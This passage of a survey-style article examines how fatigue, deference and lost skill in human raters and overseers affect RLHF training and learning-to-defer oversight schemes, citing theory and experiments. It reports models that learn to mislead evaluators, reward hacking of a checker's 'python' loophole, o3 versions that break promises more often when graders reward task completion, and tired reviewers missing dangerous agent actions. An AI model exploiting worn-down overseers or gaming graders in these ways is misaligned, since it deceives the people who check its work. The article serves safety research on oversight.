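A smaller power of ε is worse because ε is less than 1. If 1% of labels are corrupt, the three expressions are 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1. They leave out constants that depend on the problem, so they describe how the loss grows with ε, not its size. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this part of the loss.

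Deference can break the coverage condition even when few labels are corrupt, because the mistakes can be concentrated on the feature that the data cover least. In the earlier example, suppose the tool errs only on answers with invented sources, and 10% of pairs differ in whether they contain one. The guarantee for full coverage requires ε to be at most a fifth of a coverage constant. If the feature counts as 0 or 1, that constant can't exceed 0.1, so ε can't exceed 2%. Deferring half the time corrupts 40% of the labels on those pairs, or 4% of the whole dataset. It also changes another 9% of labels for the better, but those count as corrupt too, because they make the gaps look larger than they are.

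Gradual decline causes a different problem, because the developer has to choose ε in advance. If the corrupted share rises evenly from 5% to 35%, it averages 20%, and a developer who set ε to the 5% measured at the start would have no guarantee for the full dataset. Setting ε to 35% would discard many sound labels, especially on close pairs, where careful raters often disagree with the fitted scores. Mandal and colleagues also assume that scores are weighted sums of known features, and they tested the method only in a simulated grid world.

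*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents, each with its own preferences. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The limit on how much agents could still gain by deviating grows roughly as ε with full coverage, and as √ε if the data cover only the equilibrium and deviations from it by one agent at a time. Both limits also grow with the number of agents. Finding a Nash equilibrium can take impractically long, so the paper also offers a faster method for finding a weaker kind of equilibrium, again with a √ε limit.

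This version is more sensitive to falling rater accuracy because each record contains one preference per agent, and a single wrong preference corrupts the whole record. If five raters each label for one agent and err independently 5% of the time, 23% of records are corrupt. If their error rate rises to 15%, 56% are corrupt, and the theorem no longer applies because it requires ε to be below one half.

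### Rare outliers

With a stronger assumption, the learned scores can approach the true ones despite some bad labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate bias term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each label i:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b_i).

The bias b_i is zero for a sound label and can take any value up to a fixed size for an outlier. Training estimates the scores and the biases together, with a penalty on the total size of the biases so that most of them stay at zero. This limits how much any single label can affect the scores.

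If s of the n labels are outliers, then in a simplified setting

squared error of the scores ≤ constant × (s + number of prompt–answer combinations) / n.

The error vanishes as the number of labels, n, grows only if the number of wrong labels, s, grows more slowly than n. One bad week that produces 500 wrong labels meets this condition, because those labels are 5% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.05% of a million. If a rater's biased mistakes instead settle at 2%, there are 200 wrong labels in 10,000 and 20,000 in a million, so s/n stays at 0.02. If the rate keeps rising, the limit on accuracy gets worse as the project collects more data.

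The theorem depends on outliers being rare, not on the method finding them. The published penalty is 1/n per unit of bias, and a unit of bias can improve the fit by at most 1/n. A bias term therefore never improves the fit by more than its penalty, so the method reduces to ordinary training.

The method may still help in practice with a lower penalty. Bukharin and colleagues tested it in simulated robot control with several kinds of mistake, including those of a "myopic" rater who gives too much weight to the end of each clip, and it beat standard training every time. A hurried reader who judges a long answer by its last paragraph might make similar mistakes. But these results cover only a few simulated tasks, and the theorem doesn't extend them to a rater who keeps getting worse.

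### Discounting old labels

Another approach lets the target itself move. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from the observation that people's preferences change over the months or years in which a dataset accumulates. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation, uses a Bradley–Terry model in which scores depend on time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).

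To learn the scores at the present time, T, the method multiplies the training loss for a label from time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a label's weight falls to half that of the newest labels after about 14 steps and to 8% after 50.

Son and colleagues don't assume that preferences change in any particular way. They assume a drift budget, B, which limits how far the model's ideal settings move in total. For a simplified class of models with d adjustable numbers, and with enough labels at every step, the loss is at most about

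d × √B × n^(−1/4).

Quadrupling the drift doubles this limit, and halving the limit takes 16 times as many labels. The developer also has to know the budget B, because the theorem sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). With d = 8 and T = 100, γ is 0.95 when B = 2 and 0.90 when B = 8.

Like the result on outliers, this one requires the problem to grow slowly. The limit shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n. If preferences keep changing at a constant pace, B grows in proportion to n, and the limit rises as n^(1/4).

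Son and colleagues tested discounting by labelling the same kind of data with two reward models that often disagreed, switching from one to the other partway through. Discounting beat ordinary training by as much as 20% in accuracy when the switch came late and affected most pairs, and did about as well as ordinary training when nothing changed. But they scored every method on how well it predicted the newest preferences. If the later labels had come from worn-down raters, a high score would have meant that the model had learned those raters' mistakes.

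### One set of labels, two explanations

Suppose 80% of raters choose answer A over answer B at the start of a project, and that share falls by 0.8 percentage points a week. A developer who follows the majority will eventually switch to B, and how soon depends on which labels the developer uses.

| Labels used | Majority switches to B in week |
|---|---|
| Newest week only | 38 |
| All weeks, with weight falling 5% for each week of age | 53 |
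| All weeks equally | 76 |
| First 20 weeks only | never |

One explanation is that people's wishes have changed. If so, B really becomes the more popular answer in week 38, and every other row shows a delay. Discounting then clearly works better than treating all weeks equally, and relying on the first 20 weeks is the worst choice.

The other explanation is that A is still better, but an AI tool recommends B and deference rises by one percentage point a week. This produces the same labels, since (1 − δ) × 80% also falls by 0.8 points a week. Every switch to B is then a mistake, and discounting makes it happen 23 weeks earlier. The first 20 weeks are the best data to use.

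No algorithm given only the labels and their dates can distinguish between these explanations, however much data it has. A time-varying Bradley–Terry model can match any weekly share q by setting the score gap to ln(q/(1 − q)), so it will fit a change in deference perfectly and represent it as a change in preference.

Discounting also loses information when raters merely become more random. In the earlier example, 10,000 labels on close pairs were worth about 2,500 perfect ones after accuracy had fallen evenly from 90% to 60%. If the project had spread them over 100 steps and discounted them with γ = 0.95, they would have been worth only about 370. Some of that loss would occur even if accuracy had stayed at 90%, in which case discounting would cut the value from 6,400 to about 2,500. The rest occurs because discounting gives the most weight to the latest labels, which are the least accurate.

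Discounting older labels sometimes makes sense even when the raters' reliability is what has changed. New raters who are still learning the task give their worst labels first, and a team that has just been retrained may be better now than it was last month. A reward model also can't learn from old labels about a kind of answer that only the newest AI produces, so a developer may need the recent labels even if the raters were tired when they gave them.

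If a project has measured both kinds of change, it could weight each label by its reliability (1 − 2η_t for random mistakes) times its relevance. For example, a year-old label with a reliability of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.5 would get a weight of 0.4. A label from today with a reliability of 0.2 and a relevance of 1 would get a weight of 0.2. The theorems above don't cover this combination, and it wouldn't correct a reversed majority.

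### Forgetting only what seems out of date

Later work makes forgetting more selective. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, point out that someone who stops wanting short answers probably still wants accurate ones. Their system chooses among the answers of several language models and predicts how highly each user will rate them. When a rating differs from the prediction by more than is usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about the features of that answer but keeps the rest of what it has learned. In tests on PRISM with simulated changes in preference, it beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points.

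Selective forgetting would limit the damage from a tired rater, but the system can still mistake an error for a new preference. It tracks each user's typical error with an average that gives 70% of the weight to the latest rating. If that average is 0.1, one careless rating that differs from the prediction by 0.6 raises it to 0.45, and the system starts experimenting as if the user's taste had changed. Fatigue could also affect one feature more than others. Checking facts takes effort, so a tired rater may stop rewarding accuracy first, and the system would then become uncertain about how much the user values accuracy.

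### Data that could separate the explanations

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how stable people's choices are when nobody is trying to change them. They asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks, and six comparisons came up twice in every session. People changed their answers to these repeated comparisons about 6–20% of the time on average, more often when the choice was difficult.

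Some participants gradually based their choices on fewer features of the patients. An AI should learn from their later choices if they had worked out what mattered to them, but from their earlier ones if they were tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, even when they follow the same people over time. They suggest giving recent choices more weight when a change is legitimate and using noise-resistant training when it is not, but this only works if someone can tell whether the change is legitimate.

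The most direct way to find out is to have fresh, careful raters judge some of the old pairs today, without seeing the AI's recommendations. Their choices should match the recent labels if people's wishes have changed, and the old labels if the regular raters have got worse. In the example with A and B, 40% of the regular raters choose A in week 50. If deference were to blame, careful raters would still choose it 80% of the time, and about 20 labels from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. In week 10 the figures would be 72% and 80%, and detecting the difference would take about 440 labels from each group. The fresh raters need to come from the same population as the regular ones, or their values may differ for other reasons.

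Pairs with a known right answer also help, because a change in taste shouldn't make anyone worse at spotting a false date or a wrong sum. Hiding the AI's recommendation on randomly chosen pairs would test whether overseers defer to it.

Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons too. The timing matters because people are bad at recognising their own past choices. Wu secretly swapped participants' preferences between texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps. A rater who explains a label a month later may therefore be defending a choice they never made. Reasons that raters record as they choose should be more useful, though writing them takes time and could add to fatigue.

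Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify the rater, but rarely record workload, breaks or what the rater saw earlier. When only timestamps and rater identities are available, they suggest looking for shifts within a session and for several raters changing at once. A shift that returns at the end of every session looks like fatigue. A shift across the whole pool on the same day could have several causes, including new instructions or a new AI tool.

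### Training on what worn-down raters approve

The discussion so far has covered how raters' mistakes change the model. In practice, the model can also change the raters' mistakes, because training makes it produce more of whatever they approve.

For a fixed reward model, the ideal result of training is

new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(score/k),

where k is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to show how a small bias can grow. If 20% of labels come from raters whose state shifts their choices by 15 percentage points, an even pair moves from 50% to 53%. That is a score gap of only 0.12, but with k = 0.05 it makes the favoured answer 11 times as likely relative to the other.

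Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, 10% contain plain errors and 10% contain well-hidden errors. A rested overseer approves 95% of the correct answers, 10% of those with plain errors and 70% of those with hidden errors. A worn-down overseer approves 97%, 40% and 95%, respectively. If the score is the share of overseers who approve and k is 0.2, training gives the following results.

| | Before training | Trained with the rested overseer | Trained with the worn-down overseer |
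|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Plain errors | 10% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Hidden errors | 10% | 3.5% | 10.1% |
| That overseer's catch rate | 60% rested, 33% worn down | 33% | 8% |

Training improves the model in both cases. But the rested overseer's catch rate falls from 60% to 33%, even though the overseer hasn't changed, because most of the remaining errors are hidden ones. The worn-down overseer's catch rate falls from 33% to 8%, and that person now approves about 96% of answers and sees few signs of trouble. If overseers became more likely to approve confident errors than correct answers, further training would make those errors more common.

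*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence that real evaluators get worse in this way. It compared people's error rates on a model's answers before and after the model's RLHF training. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in two question-answering experiments and for 90% in a programming experiment. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. An organisation that saw only the rising error rate could easily blame its staff and replace them, which wouldn't help much.

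Worn-down raters make mistakes that are easier for a model to exploit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a person who lacks time or attention is in much the same position as one who can't see the whole output, and that training can exploit either. Paying raters a fixed amount per example makes the problem worse, because they earn more by hurrying. Ratings can also be biased without being outright wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that when raters favour answers that agree with the user, a reward model can learn that agreement is good in general, even from data that cover both sides of an issue.

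A model may also respond to what it believes about its graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

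| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version sided much more with the grader. If a model like this learned that reviewers stop reading late in the day, it might exploit a tired reviewer without further training. This is an extrapolation, because the graders in the documents were automated and the study didn't involve human fatigue.

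*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a paper on automated checkers, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow training, while errors a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's success rate ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A human overseer who reliably approves a certain style could therefore do much more harm than one who occasionally misses a hidden error.

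A checker that doesn't change can also become less reliable as the models it checks get stronger. In another study, the share of wrong answers that an automated checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as this happened. In some experiments, using a perfect checker every ten training steps turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using one every two steps. If people are similar, a few expert labels each month may not be enough to stop a model from exploiting a weakness in the regular raters.

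Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. There also appears to be no guarantee for the harder case in which the evaluator gradually becomes less reliable while the model learns from the evaluator's mistakes. The guarantees below assume that the model being trained doesn't influence the evaluator's errors.

### Which guarantees survive which kind of decline

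| Assumption | Guarantee | Fatigue and lapses | Deference and habituation | Lost skill | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are unrelated to the answers and affect under half of the labels | The majority on each pair stays right | Yes, if tired and fresh raters see the same mix and use no shortcut such as "pick the shorter one" | No, because mistakes follow the AI's advice or familiar-looking items | Usually no, because subtle errors are harder to spot | Yes, if newcomers' mistakes are random |
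| At most a known share ε of labels is corrupt, and coverage is good | Loss is limited by a power of ε | Yes, while the share stays below ε | Often no, because mistakes can cluster where coverage is thin | Only until the share passes ε | Yes, if ε allows for newcomers' mistakes |
| Outliers grow more slowly than the dataset | Scores approach the true ones | No, if biased mistakes return every shift | Only for a brief episode | No, unless retraining restores the skill | Only if newcomers soon stop making biased mistakes |
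| The newest labels show what people want, and total drift grows slowly | Loss shrinks as the dataset grows | No | No | No | Only if newcomers represent current users and judge carefully |

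## Assigning checks to an overseer who tires

A system that chooses which cases a person sees can prevent some of this decline instead of correcting for it afterwards. In this approach, called learning to defer, the system either answers each case itself or passes it to a person. It learns which to do from past cases that record both the right answer and the person's answer.

### When to ask

Mou and colleagues prove that the best rule compares the system with the person as they are at that moment:

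ask if P(person is right on this case at time t) ≥ P(system's best answer is right on this case).

Suppose a system is 90% sure that a scan is normal. It should refer the scan to a radiologist who is 95% accurate on such scans in the morning, but classify the scan itself in the afternoon if the radiologist's accuracy has dropped to 85%. Tracking the radiologist's accuracy only helps if it crosses the system's. If it drops from 99% to 92%, the system should still refer these scans to the radiologist all day.

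The rule assumes that the person's accuracy changes for reasons unrelated to the questions. If answering questions tires the person, asking now makes later answers worse. Say a person is right 95% of the time on the first case they judge and 70% on the second, while the system's confidence is 90% on the first case and 55% on the second. Under the rule, the system asks both times, which gives 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65 right answers on average. If the system answers the first case itself and asks only about the second, the average is 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85. So the system should ask only when the person's advantage on the current case is larger than the loss of accuracy that asking causes on later ones.

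### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies this idea to people who approve a coding agent's actions. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of a catch by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.2:

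reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 is perfectly reliable for the first 50 reviews, 80% reliable at the 60th, and 20% reliable from the 90th on.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and evenly spread. If the guard sends all 200 to the reviewer, the reviewer's reliability averages 48%, and they catch about 4.8 of the 10. If the guard sends only the 60 it ranks riskiest, and these include 8 of the dangerous ones, reliability averages 98% and the reviewer catches about 7.9. The guard doesn't have to rank risks very accurately, because the reviewer catches more with 60 actions than with all 200 as long as the 60 include at least five dangerous ones.

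Even a worn-out reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is better than letting them all run. Extra reviews do harm only when safe actions use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. A reviewer who saw the riskiest 60 actions first and then the other 140 would catch about 8.4 dangerous actions, more than by reviewing the 60 alone. This order could work for a batch of finished outputs, but an agent usually needs approval for one action before it can propose the next.

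Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, many of them chosen to be difficult.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best shares are high partly because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous. An ordinary stream of commands would contain far fewer dangerous ones, so the best share would probably be lower. The danger labels are also debatable. Turan alone assigned them, and when a language model played three kinds of reviewer, the cautious one judged 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

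Turan says that the shape of the result follows from the assumed curve, which has not been fitted to real people. The better policy depends on how fast reliability declines. If each review after the 50th lowered it by 0.002 instead of 0.02, sending everything would be better, because the reviewer in the example would catch 8.9 dangerous actions when the guard sent all 200 and only 8.0 when it sent the riskiest 60. The model's fresh reviewer is also unrealistically good, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught even early in a session.

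### Planning a whole session

FALCON, Zhang and colleagues' method, accounts for how asking the person now can make them less reliable later. It treats a session as a sequential decision problem. At each step, the system uses the current case and the number of cases the person has already judged to decide whether to answer or ask the person. A right answer earns one point whether it comes from the system or the person, and each question adds one to the person's workload. Because the system is trained to maximize points over the whole session, it can learn to answer an early case itself so that the person is less tired for a harder one.

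The developer also sets a workload budget, such as having the person judge between 55% and 65% of cases. During training, a penalty for asking grows while the person's share is above the upper limit, and a second penalty grows while it is below the lower one. The simulated people follow the warm-up-and-decline curve from earlier, with new random settings for each session so that the system doesn't rely on one person's curve.

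Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over every possible split of the work, from all human to all AI. On four image datasets, FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best of four methods that assume human accuracy stays constant. On one of the datasets, the researchers also varied how quickly the person tired and trained every method on each pattern of fatigue.

| How quickly the person tires | FALCON | Best method that assumes constant accuracy |
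|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapidly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

The advantage grew from under 1 point to 5 as fatigue got worse. When the person hardly tired, no mixture of person and AI did better than using one of them alone. FALCON did almost as well on these fatigue patterns without training on them specifically, which matters because an employer will rarely know in advance how an overseer will tire.

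Planning seems to account for much of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues gave one of the other methods a memory of the session but no planning, its results improved if the person received few cases and got worse if the person received many.

FALCON also performed best with a decline taken from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But the decline in the much larger Norwegian study was far smaller, so a modern screening clinic would probably gain little from using FALCON.

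### Following a person whose accuracy drifts

FALCON needs a curve that links accuracy to workload. Mou and colleagues' method instead learns when a person tends to be accurate, and updates its estimate using feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it using data from the three crowd workers described earlier, whose accuracy had changed while they sorted pictures. In the main test, simulated workers followed each person's accuracy curve. In a second test, the researchers replayed the 200 answers each worker had given.

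| Worker | Accuracy with a fixed rule | Accuracy with tracking | Gain with the worker's real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, then much worse | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| Brief lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| Gradual decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The accuracies are for the worker and the system together. The last gain is small enough to be chance.

The replayed answers are a weaker test than they seem, because Mou and colleagues estimated each worker's curve from the same 200 answers they later replayed. The system therefore already had a rough estimate of when that worker would slip. An employer couldn't know beforehand that someone would stop paying attention at the hundredth picture.

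This also explains why feedback mattered so little. When the system received no information about whether the worker's answers were right, its accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, because it could already predict the worker's accuracy almost entirely from the position in the sequence.

Feedback was more useful when the researchers added an unexpected drop of 15 percentage points in the worker's accuracy for five steps. It then contributed 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers, compared with 0.37, 0.03 and 0.05 over the same steps without the drop. This offset only part of the loss, and for the worker with the brief lapse, the advantage over a fixed rule still shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7.

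Late feedback was worse than inaccurate feedback. For the first worker, delivering feedback only every ten steps cut its contribution from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of it at random cut the contribution only to 0.27. This is discouraging for AI oversight, where an approved mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist whose accuracy followed the weekly pattern in the Basel residents' reports. When they scaled the pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, it was too weak to change any decision about whom to trust, so they amplified it in what they describe as a stress test. Tracking then raised the average area under the curve from 0.792 to 0.836. The weakness of the original pattern suggests that a fixed rule might do just as well with a normally tired radiologist.

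### Guarantees for a system that learns on the job

These systems train on many sessions before anyone uses them, but a system could also start with no knowledge of its overseers and learn as it goes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) bounds such a system's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight. The bound holds even if people come and go, their accuracy changes in any way, and the system learns only whether the answer it used was right.

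Over T cases, expected regret grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3). The extra loss per case therefore shrinks, but halving it takes eight times as many cases. The proof assumes that rules score each option by a weighted sum of the case's features, and that one such rule fits every case at least as well as any other.

Under a further condition, regret grows only as √T, so halving the average extra loss per case takes four times as many cases. The condition requires one option to have nearly all of the total score in every case. This can happen only if one of the system's own answers is almost certainly right and the available people would almost always be wrong or too costly to ask, so the faster rate applies only when there is hardly any reason to ask anyone.

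The method sometimes chooses at random so that it keeps learning about options it has stopped using. At case t, it does this with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half, which comes to about 150 of the first 1,000 cases. It picks from both the people and the system's own possible answers, so some cases receive an arbitrary answer. This may be acceptable for sorting news stories, one of the tasks in the experiments, but not for approving file deletions.

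Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study overseers who are busy instead of tired. A language model answers each query with a level of confidence, and the system either accepts the answer or adds the query to an expert's queue. The system should ask only if

cost of a mistake × P(model is wrong) > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting it causes.

In the experiments, each mistake carries a penalty of 1, each review 0.25, and each waiting query 0.03 per step. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review in each step. When the last query of the day arrives and the expert is idle, the system should request a review if the model is less than 69% likely to be right. If five queries are already waiting, it should request one only if that probability is below 27%.

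The system starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and it can estimate this only from completed reviews. If the model is right 60% of the time at some level, there is a 22% chance that its first three reviewed answers are all correct. A system that treated this perfect record as the model's true accuracy would accept every later answer at that level without review, so it would never collect the data needed to correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy that stays low until enough reviews have been completed.

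With K confidence levels, their method's regret grows at most roughly as √(KT), or as K × log T if the model's accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the point where asking becomes worthwhile. They also prove that no method can do much better in general.

Neither guarantee covers a person who tires because the system keeps asking. Dang and colleagues allow accuracy to change but assume the changes don't depend on what the system does, while Saketos and colleagues assume the experts are always right. FALCON models this kind of fatigue but has no guarantee.

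The problem gets harder when several agents share one overseer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that can look for missing information, continue with other work or ask the overseer. Each answer delays the other tasks waiting for the overseer, so the paper recommends coordinating the questions centrally and penalizing each one according to the attention it uses. It also warns against judging agents by how often they ask, because agents that can withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves should ask more often, and the overall result is still better.

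### Cases the overseer never sees

A system that stops asking a tired overseer can't detect when they have recovered. Suppose the system is 90% accurate and stopped asking its overseer when their accuracy dropped to 60% before lunch. If they have since returned to 95%, the system has no new answers that would show it.

Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally asking the overseer just to gather feedback. If the system sent the overseer one case in 20 at random, it would get five answers over the next 100 cases. A recovered overseer would get all five right 77% of the time, compared with 8% for one still at 60% accuracy. If the overseer had not recovered, the five questions would cause 1.5 extra mistakes on average. Seeded test items would provide the same information without putting real cases at risk, but they would add to the overseer's workload.

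A more serious objection is that the system has to identify which of its own answers are doubtful. Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. On medical exam questions, accuracy hardly varied with the level of agreement unless all 20 answers agreed, and even then the better model was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated these scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best method. Turan's guard had a similar weakness. It would have had to send the reviewer almost every safe action to avoid letting any dangerous one through.

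An overseer who sees only the cases the system is unsure about can't catch its confident mistakes, and catching those may be the main reason to have an overseer. Sending the overseer a small random sample of the confident cases as well would at least show how common such mistakes are.

Reviewing fewer cases also gives the overseer less practice, so a policy that protects their accuracy this afternoon could lower it over the coming year. The lower limit in FALCON's budget could also serve as a minimum amount of practice, but none of these models accounts for skill fading with disuse.

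Selection has an advantage that the models leave out, because people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. In the example with 200 actions, 5% of all actions are dangerous, compared with 13% of the riskiest 60, so the reviewer might do better on those 60 than Turan's formula predicts.

All of this evidence comes from simulated people, except the replay of three crowd workers' answers. Mou and colleagues chose those three because their accuracy had changed. Very few workers in the dataset got much worse, so a system that tracked all of them would have had little to correct in most cases.

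### Rotation and shift limits

An organisation can also limit how much each person does before someone else takes over, which doesn't require predicting anyone's mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Working unassisted some of the time would also give them practice. These proposals are untested, but Turan's formula gives a rough idea of how rotation might compare with selection. The table uses the earlier example of 200 actions and a capacity of 50.

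| Arrangement | Dangerous actions caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer checks all 200 | 4.8 |
| One reviewer checks the riskiest 60 | 7.9 |
| Two reviewers check 100 each | 7.6 |
| Four reviewers check 50 each | 10 |
| One reviewer stops after the first 50, and the rest run unchecked | 2.5 |

Adding a second reviewer helps about as much here as a guard that ranks risks well, and it still helps if the guard is wrong. Two people could catch all ten dangerous actions if they took turns of 50 checks and recovered fully between turns, but the formula doesn't cover recovery.

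The last row shows that a shift limit can do harm if nobody plans for the remaining work. Either someone else has to review it or the agent has to wait.

The studies of baggage screeners and mammogram readers suggest that fixed limits may add little when people can already choose their own breaks. Rotation may work less well for reviewing agents than for reviewing scans, because a reviewer who takes over halfway through a long task doesn't know what the agent has already done. It would also do little to reduce deference if the new reviewer trusts the AI just as much.

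Rotation also needs enough people. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates how long adding reviewers can prevent overload when the amount of review work grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% a year, doubling review capacity once postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left before overload, however long that is. The calculation is theoretical, and Naito developed it for institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much people submit. A company that runs its own agents can reduce the review work by running fewer of them at once.
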